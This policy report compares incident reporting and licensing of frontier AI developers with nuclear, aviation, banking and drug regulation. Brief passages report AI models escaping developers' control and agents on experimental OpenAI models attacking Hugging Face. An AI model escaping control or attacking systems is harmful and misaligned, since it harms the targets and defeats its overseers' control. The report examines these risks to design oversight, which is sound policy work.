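Whistleblower protection raises the chance of detection from 10% to 40%. In the starting position, hiding the incident still costs $8 million less than reporting it. Adding either immunity or the heavier fine makes reporting cheaper. If the chance of detection stays at 10%, reporting is cheaper only in the last row of the table.

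SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. If that were the fine for concealment, reporting would be less expensive than concealing only if the chance of detection exceeded 95%. The FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day would reach the table's $100 million after 100 days without a report. But the regulator has to be willing to impose the fine. Outsiders can detect a missing clinical trial report with near certainty, yet regulators have so far imposed no fines for one.

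Heavy fines can also deter a company from reporting once it has missed the deadline. The fine grows daily, so the company may stay silent and hope not to be caught. A period in which late reporters pay much less would give it a reason to report.

Immunity is the more awkward remedy because it also gives developers less reason to prevent incidents. In the example, a developer that reports honestly pays $8 million for its failure instead of $20 million. The FAA limits this problem by excluding deliberate violations and allowing no second waiver within five years of a violation. Pilots have kept reporting under this limited immunity, although critics warned Congress in 1979 and 1980 that narrowing it would cut off information.

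That version protects individuals. The FAA has a separate programme for companies, which generally spares an airline a fine if it promptly discloses its own inadvertent violation and fixes the cause. This is probably the better model for AI developers. It would not stop victims from suing, and a developer that ignored a known danger would get no protection.

Some protection for developers that report incidents seems necessary, because California's attorney general has used OpenAI's own count of incidents against the company. ARI's proposal never to punish developers merely for making a truthful disclosure would help only a little, because they mostly fear punishment for the conduct they disclose.

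### Employees who speak up

Employees often know about incidents that their company has decided not to report, but reporting one can end their careers. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against certain employees who warn the authorities, or a manager with power to act, about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep anyone who uses it informed.

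SB 53's whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility and weakened other safeguards, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An engineer who builds training software and sees evidence of a cover-up may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer for reporting a suspected violation of law, but many dangerous things a developer can do are legal. Extending SB 53's protection to all staff and contractors would place little burden on honest companies.

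Money also affects whether employees report problems, because AI researchers can have millions of dollars in company shares. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing employees with the loss of vested equity if they criticised the company. SB 53 protects employees from retaliation but doesn't reward them for reporting. The federal securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases. Rewards would bring in more tips, including more bad ones, and might tempt someone to let a problem grow before reporting it.

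### Paperwork, staff and secrets

The questions in a mandatory report partly determine whether companies will treat it as a form to fill in, which is a common objection to reporting duties. Nuclear operators must explain causes and list similar earlier events in their 60-day report, so a reader can notice when the same cause appears twice. SB 53 does not require incident reports to explain causes. A short first notice followed by a fuller report after 60 days would take longer to write but would be much harder to fake.

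Too many reports can also bury the important ones. The NRC found this after years of experience, and in 2000 it gave operators more time to report less urgent events and stopped requiring some reports that had little safety value. In 2018 the industry's trade association asked it to end all required calls about non-emergency events, arguing that on-site inspectors already knew about them. AI regulators have no inspectors on site, so they can't cut reports as freely. They could still start with a broad definition of reportable events and drop the categories that turn out to be useless.

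Reports are of little use if nobody competent reads them. NASA says its analysts include active and retired pilots, retired controllers and mechanics. An AI regulator would need people with equivalent experience and would have to compete with the developers for them. One contributor to *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, has since joined California's emergency office, while another has gone to Anthropic and a third to OpenAI. Governments can pay more for a small specialist team or share one between states.

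Companies also worry that reports will leak trade secrets or help attackers. Confidential filing addresses much of this concern, but governments get hacked too. In January 2024, intruders broke into the federal system that chemical plants used to submit their security plans, although investigators found no sign that they had taken any. The sensible precaution is to collect less information, since a regulator can learn that a developer has lost control of a model without holding instructions for repeating the attack.

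NASA's method of removing names would work badly for AI. Thousands of pilots could have made a reported mistake, but only a few companies build leading AI models, and their engineers would soon guess which one a report concerned. To learn from one another, developers will probably need something like the nuclear industry's institute, where members know whose failure they are discussing and agree to keep it private. Competition would make this harder for AI developers than for power companies, which mostly serve different customers.

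### The objection to compelled speech

In the United States, companies can also argue that a reporting duty violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services, if the requirement reasonably served a public interest and was not unduly burdensome. Courts are usually much stricter about laws that compel businesses to express opinions.

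The most worrying precedent for California is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). The state had required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The federal appeals court for the western states held that this requirement was probably unconstitutional because it made companies express views on controversial subjects. The reports went to the attorney general, so having companies report to an official does not by itself avoid the problem.

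An incident notice is fairly safe from this challenge because it reports facts, such as the date of a theft and a plain description of it, and governments routinely demand similar facts from airlines and nuclear plants. A published safety framework is more vulnerable, because a developer has to explain what it regards as a catastrophic risk and how it judges whether a model poses one. The developer could argue that this forces it to take sides in a public controversy. The state could reply that the framework describes the developer's own engineering, not its opinion of what other people say. The state's argument seems better, though a court might not accept all of it.

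Lawmakers can reduce the risk by asking for the tests a company ran, their results and the precautions it took, instead of its general views on danger. They could also make more of the reports confidential, but that would make it harder for outsiders to check whether companies comply. DeVito and colleagues could measure compliance with the clinical trials law only because the register was public.

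## How licensing works in other high-risk industries

A licence is official permission to do something otherwise unlawful, and the holder keeps it only by continuing to meet its conditions. A company that needs a licence must wait for officials to approve it before starting work, whereas a company that only has a duty to report can carry on working while officials read the report.

### What counts as a licence

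A company has to do much less to register than to get a licence. A factory that makes medicines for the American market must register with the FDA every year, but it only has to identify itself and list its products. The FDA does not endorse the factory by accepting the form.

Certification against a standard is usually voluntary. A private auditor confirms that a company follows a published standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for managing AI systems. A company that loses its certificate may lose customers, but it can lawfully stay in business. An airline's FAA certificate is a licence despite its name, because the airline cannot lawfully sell seats without it.

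Product approval covers one product and does not establish that the firm behind it is competent. Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), can assess a reactor design separately from any site. ONR does not require an approved design before it licenses an operator, and an operator with an approved design can still fail to get a licence.

In Britain, ONR grants a nuclear site licence to a particular company after judging whether that company can run the site safely. If another company takes over, it needs a new licence. The operator also needs an environmental permit for its radioactive waste and may need planning permission. These permits deal with the use of the site and its effects on land, neighbours and pollution. Under the official guidance, *RSR permits for nuclear licensed sites*, the environmental permit's conditions include a waste plan and an environmental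 safety case for the whole site.

Governments license companies such as banks and airlines, people such as pilots, and facilities such as American power reactors. They can also license specific activities, so British regulators may authorise a firm to accept deposits but not to sell insurance. Most high-risk industries need several permissions, because a well-designed aircraft is still unsafe if the airline neglects it. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) suggests that a government could license the data centre, the developer, the release of a model, or all three.

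### The American reactor licence

A company that wants to run a power reactor in the United States can apply for a construction permit and later an operating licence, or for a combined licence that covers both. The main document in the application is a safety analysis report, which runs to thousands of pages. It describes the site and the design, and contains calculations of how the plant would respond to possible accidents. Engineers at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) send the company written questions and repeat some of the calculations with their own computer models.

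The company bears the burden of proof. It must give the NRC "reasonable assurance" that the plant will not endanger the public, and the NRC can refuse a licence without proving that the plant is dangerous. People who live nearby can challenge the application before a panel of judges. A committee of outside experts also reviews new reactors, but the NRC is narrowing the committee's role. Under a rule due to take effect in February 2027, the NRC would no longer have to send the committee licence renewal applications, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026).

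Each licence includes detailed operating limits. If one of a plant's two emergency cooling systems fails, for example, the operator typically has 72 hours to repair it or must start shutting the reactor down. The licence contains many small deadlines like this, each with a set consequence if the operator misses it. The people at the controls also need personal licences, and must pass a written examination and an operating test to get them.

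The NRC's resident inspectors can watch the control room at any hour. The operator may change equipment or procedures without NRC approval if its own engineers conclude that the change would raise the risk of an accident by no more than a minimal amount. Changes that would raise the risk further require a licence amendment. Inspectors check a sample of the engineers' judgements, so the system relies only partly on the operator's honesty.

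### Britain's 36 conditions

Britain leaves more of the detail to the operator. According to ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), an applicant must be a company that will itself control safety on the site, even if it has a parent company. It must show that the site is suitable and that it will have the right to occupy the site for long enough. For a power station, which has to be dismantled at the end of its life, that can mean several hundred years. The company also needs enough in-house expertise to understand the design and judge its contractors' work.

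The law requires Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) to attach whatever safety conditions it considers necessary to a nuclear site licence. ONR attaches the same 36 conditions to every licence. They apply from design to decommissioning and cover areas including training, incidents, emergency plans, maintenance and waste. Condition 36 requires the operator to keep enough money and staff to operate safely, and to assess changes to its organisation. An operator that wanted to cut its safety team would first have to assess how the cut would affect safety.

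Most of the conditions set a goal, and the company decides how to reach it. ONR inspectors judge whether the company's arrangements are good enough and whether its staff follow them. ONR can refuse to let work begin until the arrangements improve, whereas California cannot reject a weak safety framework under SB 53.

A new operator can meet the 36 conditions in stages. When it applies, it needs arrangements for eight of them, including training, management systems and safety documents. Others must be ready when ONR grants the licence, and the rest before the work they concern begins. ONR may also ask the operator to do a period of "shadow working", following its procedures as if it already had a licence.

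The operator's central document is the safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular activity will be safe. The operator must revise it as the project advances. ONR sets hold points, stages that the operator cannot pass without permission, and assesses the safety case at each one. Typical hold points come before the first concrete is poured for a safety-related building, before fuel arrives, and before the first chain reaction. ONR can therefore license a company before seeing the full safety case for construction. It checks that the company is fit and the site suitable before granting the licence, and assesses the plant later at the hold points.

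Once the plant is running, a nominated inspector oversees it and the operator must periodically review its safety. Condition 22 also requires the operator to control modifications, and ONR can require its own consent for the important ones. ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) lists the powers in each condition, which include consents, approvals and directions. Once ONR has approved a document, the operator cannot change it without ONR's further approval. By contrast, a frontier developer can rewrite its safety framework at any time, provided that it publishes the change.

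The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) charges applicants for its time. The wait for a licence varies widely. ONR licensed Hinkley Point C in 2012, about 16 months after the application. Sizewell C, which uses nearly the same design, took almost four years, from June 2020 to May 2024. By 2022 ONR was satisfied on most points, and the main obstacles were the company's unsettled ownership and the land it had yet to acquire, rather than the design.

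### The American order to decide within 18 months

The NRC also charges by the hour, at $337 for most work and $154 for much of its work on advanced reactors, according to NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). The agency counts 1,481 productive hours in a reviewer's year, so 20 reviewers working for 18 months would cost an applicant about $15 million at the full rate and $6.8 million at the lower one. Preparing the application can cost far more. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it spent over $500 million getting its first design ready for the NRC. The review then took about three and a half years.

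In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to make licensing decisions faster. His executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), calls for a decision on any new reactor within 18 months, and within a year on whether an existing one may keep running. The NRC may pause these deadlines only if the applicant is at fault. The order accuses the NRC of profiting from delay and holding back the industry. It notes that 133 of the reactors the country authorised between 1954 and 1978 were completed, while only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation.

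Those two reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, are weak evidence for the accusation. The NRC took almost four years to license them, from March 2008 to February 2012, but the first did not enter service until July 2023. A decision in 18 months would have saved about two and a half of those fifteen years. The NRC licensed a dozen other reactors in the same decade, but their owners cancelled or shelved them, mostly because of cost and weak demand. The NRC may still be partly to blame, because safety rules can make construction more expensive, but faster decisions alone would probably not have produced many more reactors.

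The order's penalty for lateness is a fixed cap on the fees for each application. The cap took effect in August 2026, and NRC (2026) presented it as a way to make costs predictable. It looks weak as a penalty because the law requires the NRC to recover nearly all its budget from the industry, apart from some excluded activities. This year that means about $819 million out of $971.5 million. Fees that the cap prevents the NRC from charging an applicant may be added to the annual fees of other licence holders, who did nothing to cause the delay.

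The NRC left the 12- and 18-month limits to a later rule. The order also gave it until 23 November 2026 to rewrite its regulations. In March its officials said they were on target, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). But the main overhaul of reactor licensing was still a proposal when Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* reported on it in September.

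Public hearings, which often took years, have changed more. They used to start only after the NRC's staff had finished their technical review. Now a hearing will begin soon after the judges accept an objection, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the NRC expects most hearings to finish within about 11 to 13.5 months and the simplest in under six. The rule covers proceedings announced from 3 December 2026, so it is too early to know whether it works.

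One current case suggests how much the length of a review depends on the applicant. Reviews of nuclear fuel plants typically took 18 to 20 months before the overhaul. The NRC planned to review Orano's proposed enrichment plant in Tennessee in about 11 months, partly because the company said it resembled an earlier design. When Orano asked for more time, it had answered only about half of the NRC's questions, and the two designs had less in common than expected. The review will now take until June 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Pushes Orano Project Ike Review to June 2027* (2026).

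In October the NRC also decided that applicants could reuse test data from reactors built for the Energy Department or the military. They must still prove that the commercial plant meets every requirement and explain how it differs from the tested one, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. Reusing the data could save time without lowering the standard, if the NRC has people who can tell which differences matter. The agency budgeted for about 121 fewer staff on direct safety and licensing work in 2026 than in 2025. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reported that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks". Giving a smaller, less experienced staff a shorter time limit is risky.

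### Separate certificates in aviation

The FAA certifies the design of an airliner, the factory that builds it, each finished aircraft and the airline that flies it. For the design, the manufacturer and the FAA first agree on which rules apply, a list called the certification basis. The manufacturer proposes how it will show that the design meets each rule, by calculation, laboratory test or flight test. It then carries out the work, and the FAA or someone acting for it decides whether the design complies.

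Some of the rules are numerical. A failure that could destroy a large airliner must be "extremely improbable", which FAA guidance puts at about one per billion flight hours. Nobody can test this directly, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead calculate the probability from the failure rates of individual parts, and the result would mean very little without the records of those rates from testing and decades of service.

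A factory gets its certificate by showing that it can build every aircraft to the approved design, which requires a different check from reviewing the design itself. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the four bolts that should have held it. The approved design included the bolts, so a better design review would not have prevented the accident.

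An airline has to show the FAA that it has qualified managers, trained crews, sound manuals and a working maintenance programme. It also makes proving flights without paying passengers, normally for at least 50 hours with each new type of aircraft. The FAA then issues operations specifications, which list what the airline may fly and where. FAA inspectors ride in cockpits and examine maintenance records, and the airline needs their approval to add another type of aircraft.

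Manufacturers also need approval for significant design changes, but they do not always have to apply for a new certificate. Boeing obtained approval for the 737 MAX between 2012 and 2017 by amending a certificate from the 1960s. Amending a certificate is sensible for a new engine on a familiar aircraft, but it can also leave old features beside new ones.

*Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes approving AI models much as the FAA certifies aircraft, calls the FAA's process remarkably successful and cites only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That figure is out of date, because 67 people died in January 2025 when an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington. It also leaves out the two 737 MAX crashes, which happened abroad in aircraft that the FAA had certified. Flying is still extremely safe, but aircraft certification is only one reason.

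### When the manufacturer does the checking

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every design, so it has long appointed private individuals to do some of the work. In 2005 it created a system that lets large manufacturers run whole units of employees who approve designs on the FAA's behalf. The manufacturer selects and pays these employees. Boeing's unit had roughly 1,500 people, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw it.

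The 737 MAX exposed the weakness of this arrangement. A fault in a single sensor could cause its MCAS software to push the nose down. During development, Boeing increased the distance the software could move the tail surface from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found in its final report that key FAA staff did not know about the change, and that the FAA had delegated much of the safety assessment to Boeing. The committee also cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the employees who acted for the FAA reported undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

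The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that ending delegation would require about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. In 2020 Congress kept the system but tightened it. The FAA must now approve the individuals who act for it, and manufacturers may not interfere with their work. The agency must also itself review the critical features of a new design before delegating work on them.

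The FAA took back the final inspection of new 737 MAX aircraft from Boeing in 2019. It did not let the company resume any of those inspections until September 2025, and then only in alternate weeks.

Delegation works best for routine checks against settled rules. It is much more dangerous for new features, where a judgement can cost the company a lot of money and the regulator may not know what to ask. Nearly every safety question about a frontier AI model is like those about new features. The FRONTIER Act's outside verifiers would avoid the worst conflict of interest, but the developer would still hire them, and a verifier with perhaps five possible clients would find it hard to risk losing one.

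### Bank charters and resident examiners

A bank charter licenses a company. People who want to open a national bank in the United States apply to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, part of the Treasury. They submit a business plan with financial projections and name the proposed owners and managers. The office examines these people's finances, experience and criminal records, and can reject a chief executive it considers unfit.

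The office aims to decide within 120 days of receiving a complete application. A successful group gets only preliminary approval. It generally has a year to raise its capital and 18 months to open, and the office inspects its preparations before the bank can open. A bank that takes deposits from the public also needs insurance from a second agency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which makes its own assessment.

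The main condition for keeping a bank licence is capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A bank generally needs common equity equal to at least 4.5% of its assets, after weighting them for risk, and another 2.5% if it wants to pay dividends freely. Examiners can check these ratios, although banks can manipulate the risk weights and regulators have often set them badly.

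Examiners work all year at the largest banks and fully examine smaller ones every 12 or 18 months. They read each bank's loan files as well as its summaries, and give the bank a confidential rating from one to five. A bank needs permission to merge, and anyone who wants to buy control of it must notify the regulator first. A new bank usually needs consent before departing significantly from its business plan. A comparable rule for AI would require a developer that had described its business as selling a chatbot to get consent before using its models to automate its own research.

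Good access does not guarantee that supervisors will act. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve reported that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers.

Chartering may also keep out competitors. More than 100 new banks opened in a typical year before the 2008 financial crisis, and only a handful a year in the decade after it. Tougher regulation may explain part of the fall, but Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated that at least three quarters of it would have happened anyway, because low interest rates and a weak economy made new banks unprofitable.

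### Staged trials for medicines

American drug regulation took its modern form after two disasters. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine that contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The company had tested the medicine's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. A 1938 law required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety and gave the FDA 60 days to object. If the FDA did nothing, the company could sell the drug.

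In the early 1960s, a company could sell a new drug in the United States unless the FDA objected before a deadline. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly finding its application incomplete, which restarted the review period. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. In 1962 Congress required companies to wait for the FDA's approval and to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe.

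A drug company today begins with laboratory and animal tests. It sends the results to the FDA, which has 30 days to stop the first trial in people. That trial usually involves a few dozen volunteers and tests mainly for harmful effects. The next one tests doses and early signs of benefit in up to a few hundred patients. The final trials compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of people, and the company has to state in advance what result would count as success. Each stage exposes more people only after a smaller group has come through safely. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market.

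The company must then provide "substantial evidence" that the drug works. FDA reviewers receive the detailed data and often reanalyse it themselves, and inspectors may visit the factory and the trial sites. An application with clinical data cost about $4.7 million in fees in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. That is small compared with the cost of developing a drug, which most estimates put between $1 billion and $3 billion, including the cost of failed drugs. The standard review takes ten months to a year, while the trials usually take six years or more. Most of the delay therefore comes from gathering evidence, so a faster regulator could shorten it only slightly.

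After approval, the company must report serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days, and the FDA can order new studies. The company needs advance approval for major manufacturing changes but can list minor ones in an annual report. The FDA approves a drug for stated uses, but doctors may lawfully prescribe it for others. A general-purpose AI model has far more possible uses than any drug, so a regulator could not test each of them before release.

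### What licensing depends on

Licensing began in each of these industries before all the necessary tests and experience existed. The American government licensed its first commercial reactors in the 1950s with very little operating experience, and the 1938 drug law came before large randomised trials. By demanding evidence, regulators helped create the missing tests. A lack of tests is therefore a poor reason to rule out licensing forever, though it does make many mistakes likely at first.

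Speed is a harder problem for AI. A reactor takes years to build and then runs for decades, so the NRC can learn from one plant before it licenses the next. At the pace Anthropic reports, the length of tasks AI models can complete would grow about 23-fold in the 18 months the NRC may take to review a reactor. A regulator that took that long to review an AI model would be approving something obsolete. It could avoid this by licensing the company and setting hold points for each new model, much as ONR does, but it would have to complete each assessment in weeks.

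It would also need people who could do so. Smith wrote in January 2024 that AI evaluation was at an early stage and that the federal government lacked the necessary expertise. Both have improved since then, but so have the models. The table applies these tests to frontier AI as of late 2026. The judgements in the third column are based on facts from the sources named beside them.

| What licensing depends on | Example from an older industry | Does frontier AI have it in late 2026? | Source |
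| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed tests | Drug trials with a measure of success fixed in advance | Only in part. Evaluators can measure some abilities, but not the longest tasks reliably, and the main federal bill would let developers set their own risk thresholds | METR; FRONTIER Act |
| Accident data | Failure rates of aircraft parts | Very little. Developers have disclosed some escapes weeks or months late, and California's annual reports begin only in 2027 | CNA; Fisher Phillips |
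| A stable product | Reactors licensed for 40 years | No. The length of task that models can complete doubles about every four months | Anthropic |
| A regulator with staff as expert as the firm's | Resident bank examiners | Not yet. A federal centre tests five companies' models by agreement, but no American statute has created a licensing body | CSIS; Tam |
| Few and identifiable applicants | National banks, each with a named owner and managers | Yes. Roughly five companies would fall in the top tier of the FRONTIER Act | *Congress moves at tech pace* |
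| Clear stages at which to require permission | The first chain reaction in a reactor | Mostly. Training and release are distinct stages, but a developer can use a model internally without releasing it | *Certified Safe*; Smith |

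## The case for and against licensing frontier developers

No American law requires a frontier developer to hold a licence, but people have been drafting such a requirement since 2023. They disagree about whether the licence should permit training a model, releasing one, running a large data centre, or operating as an AI company at all.

### What the proposals would license

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, describes two kinds of licence. A deployment licence would let a developer release a model widely as long as it met a set of safety standards. A development licence would apply earlier, and could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each training run. The paper argues that licensing is justified only for the riskiest work, where weaker rules look inadequate,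 and warns that it could be excessive for the models of the time.

*Certified Safe* proposes approval in stages. A developer planning a training run above a high computing threshold would first need a training authorisation. To get it, the developer would provide a timetable, estimate how the model's abilities would grow and show that agreed security measures were in place. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would propose experiments to test each one. If the finished model met every requirement, the regulator would issue a "deployment card" with conditions for its use. The early estimates matter because a model whose abilities far exceeded them would show that the developer could not predict what it was building.

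Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework in 2023 that called for licensing advanced models, as Smith notes. An independent body would have issued the licences and audited the applicants. Their 2025 bill, S. 2938, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and ban developers from releasing an advanced model unless they took part, but they would not have to pass the tests. The bill also asks the department to propose a permanent system of oversight, so Congress could later require developers to pass.

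ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, from a campaign group that wants to prevent superintelligence, proposes three licences:

- a training licence for models above 10²⁵ operations, which would require a plan for reducing risks and for shutting the model down;
- a compute licence for cloud companies and data centres able to perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second, which would have to track their hardware and know their customers;
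- an application licence for anyone building a product on a licensed model, with automatic approval for products much like existing ones.

The compute threshold is low. About 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips can reach it in theory, and a data centre of that size would need more than three years to train a model at the training threshold. The licence would therefore cover many universities and ordinary businesses. ControlAI would also ban some capabilities in models of any size, including general intelligence above the human level and the ability to improve other AI systems. Leading developers already use their models to help build the next ones, so the second ban would stop work that is under way.

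Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed charter system is broader still. According to her office's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), every AI company would need a charter to do business in the United States and would have to seek approval again every ten years. Executives would certify compliance every quarter, under penalty of perjury. Broadband Breakfast reports that each company would also need an independent chief safety officer and a board that included a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate.

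Ten years is a very long licence term for a technology that changes this fast, so regulators would have to rely mainly on the quarterly certifications. Unlike a fine on the company, these would put executives personally at risk of prosecution for lying, but an executive could still sincerely certify an unsafe model as safe.

Many of the charter's terms have little to do with catastrophic risk. A company could not own both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on, take part in search or social media, or use copyrighted work without permission and payment. Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* calls revoking a charter for particularly egregious conduct a corporate death penalty. Jayapal's office argues that the harms have a common cause in the companies' business models, and that lobbyists can defeat separate bills more easily. But under a combined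 bill, a regulator with a few dozen safety specialists might spend its time on corporate structure and copyright. The framework also does not define "AI company", so nobody can yet say how many businesses would need a charter.

The table shows which designs would let an authority refuse permission because it found a model or company unsafe.

| Proposal | What needs permission | Could the authority refuse on safety grounds? |
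| --- | --- | --- |
| Anderljung and colleagues | Wide release, and possibly training | Yes |
| *Certified Safe* | Training, then release | Yes, at either stage |
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework, 2023 | Developing advanced models | Yes |
| S. 2938 | Release | No, if the developer takes part in the tests |
| ControlAI | Training, large-scale computing and applications | Yes |
| National AI Charter Act | Operating as an AI company, and releasing a high-risk system | Yes |
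| FRONTIER Act | Working as an independent verifier | Only to the verifier |

### Licensing the auditors

The FRONTIER Act would license the verifiers that check the very large developers, but not the developers themselves. This would need fewer government staff, because officials would judge a handful of verifiers instead of every model. Verifiers could also pay higher salaries than the civil service and hire people who understand the technology. If a verifier did poor work, the Under Secretary could withdraw its licence without interrupting any developer's business.

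The obvious weakness is that the developer hires and pays the verifier. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides good experimental evidence on this problem from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

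A licence alone would not have produced that result, because Gujarat's regulator already accredited its auditors. The FRONTIER Act could copy what worked there by having the Under Secretary assign verifiers and pay them from a levy on developers. Rechecking the verifiers' work would be harder, because an inspector can measure the smoke from a chimney a second time but has no such measurement for a model's catastrophic risk.

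Even an honest verifier would have limited power, because the developer would not have to pass its assessment. Licensing the developer would make passing a condition of continuing to operate.

### Harm that no company could pay for

Supporters of licensing developers rely on four claims: the worst harms are too large for fines or damages to deter or repair, the danger arises before a model goes on sale, officials can tell whether precautions are good enough, and the burden can fall on only a few companies. If any of these claims is wrong, the case for a licence over a reporting duty or a fine is much weaker.

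Jayapal's office says that fines neither undo the damage nor truly deter companies from causing it again. Economists make this argument more precisely. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage, and a $1 billion safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent $2.5 billion of expected damage (0.5% of $500 billion), so it is well worth buying.

But a company with $100 billion in assets can't lose more than $100 billion, however much damage it does. The safeguard therefore reduces its expected loss by only $0.5 billion, half of what the safeguard costs. A company that cared only about money would buy the safeguard only if it had more than $200 billion to lose. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof", because no court can make it pay for all the damage.

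A licence could require the safeguard regardless of the company's wealth, but the regulator would have to know how well the safeguard worked. If it reduced the chance of disaster only from 1% to 0.9%, requiring it would waste money, because it would cost $1 billion and prevent $0.5 billion of expected damage.

The example also shows the argument's limits. The American definitions of catastrophic risk start at $1 billion of damage, and every company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier has had revenues of more than $5 billion. Those companies could pay for a disaster at the lower end of the definition, and the richest could pay for much worse. Lawmakers could also strengthen liability without requiring licences. American nuclear operators, for example, must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident at any reactor. Together, the insurance and the fund provide roughly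 $16 billion.

Insurance works less well for AI because insurers have almost no record of AI disasters to base prices on. Victims would also struggle to prove which model, if any, had helped someone make a weapon. If they could prove it only half the time, the company's expected loss would halve again. Money also cannot compensate people who have died. The claim therefore holds for the extreme cases that most concern supporters of licensing, but it does not justify using licences to address everything that could go wrong with AI.

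### Danger before release

A licence that covered only release would miss the harm a model can cause before any customer uses it. Anderljung and colleagues point out that someone could steal a model during development, and that developers use models internally and with small groups of testers before releasing them. Smith adds that a hostile state could steal a powerful model trained in a data centre with poor security.

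In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI was still testing the models, so a deployment licence would not have applied. A development licence could have required a secure test environment, but OpenAI thought it already had one. The condition would therefore have helped only if an inspector had found a flaw that the company's own engineers had missed.

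Some laws already require permission at this stage because the research itself is dangerous. American law requires special certificates for experimental aircraft, and most laboratories that hold dangerous germs and toxins must register, assess their security and accept inspections, as Anderljung and colleagues note.

Detecting violations is the harder problem. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine the assumptions behind drug approval. A drug company would struggle to hide a trial, because it needs hospitals and patients and must register the drug before testing it in people. It would also struggle to sell an unapproved drug on a large scale, because insurers would refuse to pay for it. A frontier developer, by contrast, trains and uses its models on computers that outsiders can't monitor. *Certified Safe* lists unauthorised deployment, including use inside the company, first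 among five challenges for its own scheme.

A law can make concealment harder. ControlAI's compute licence would give the regulator a second source of information, because the owner of a data centre would have to know who was using it. *Certified Safe* recommends better ways to track and detect large-scale computing, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. These measures would probably reveal a training run that used tens of thousands of chips for months, but they would be much less likely to reveal what a company did with a model it had already trained.

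### A licence for the model or the company

Licensing each model requires a legal definition of a model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that models are the wrong thing to regulate. Ball joined the White House's science office after co-writing the paper, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale.

Their main example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. It improved on earlier models partly by using more computation on each question, which a threshold for training computation does not count. A smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10²⁶ operations but beat many larger models at mathematics and coding. Dozens or hundreds of small models working together could also be more dangerous than one large model above the threshold.

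To count training operations, a regulator would also have to decide whether to include computation used for generating training data or repeating a failed run, and when a modified model becomes a new one. A developer could exploit these rules to stay just below the threshold.

A law could avoid the counting by applying when a model shows a dangerous ability, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would give developers a reason not to look for one. They would instead regulate any company that spent more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. The rules could then cover staff vetting, the protection of secret training methods and the internal use of models, as well as the models themselves.

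Some supporters of licensing compare AI developers with banks. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. An AI system that millions of people use is more like the bank's product, because attackers keep finding new ways to manipulate it and the developer keeps changing it.

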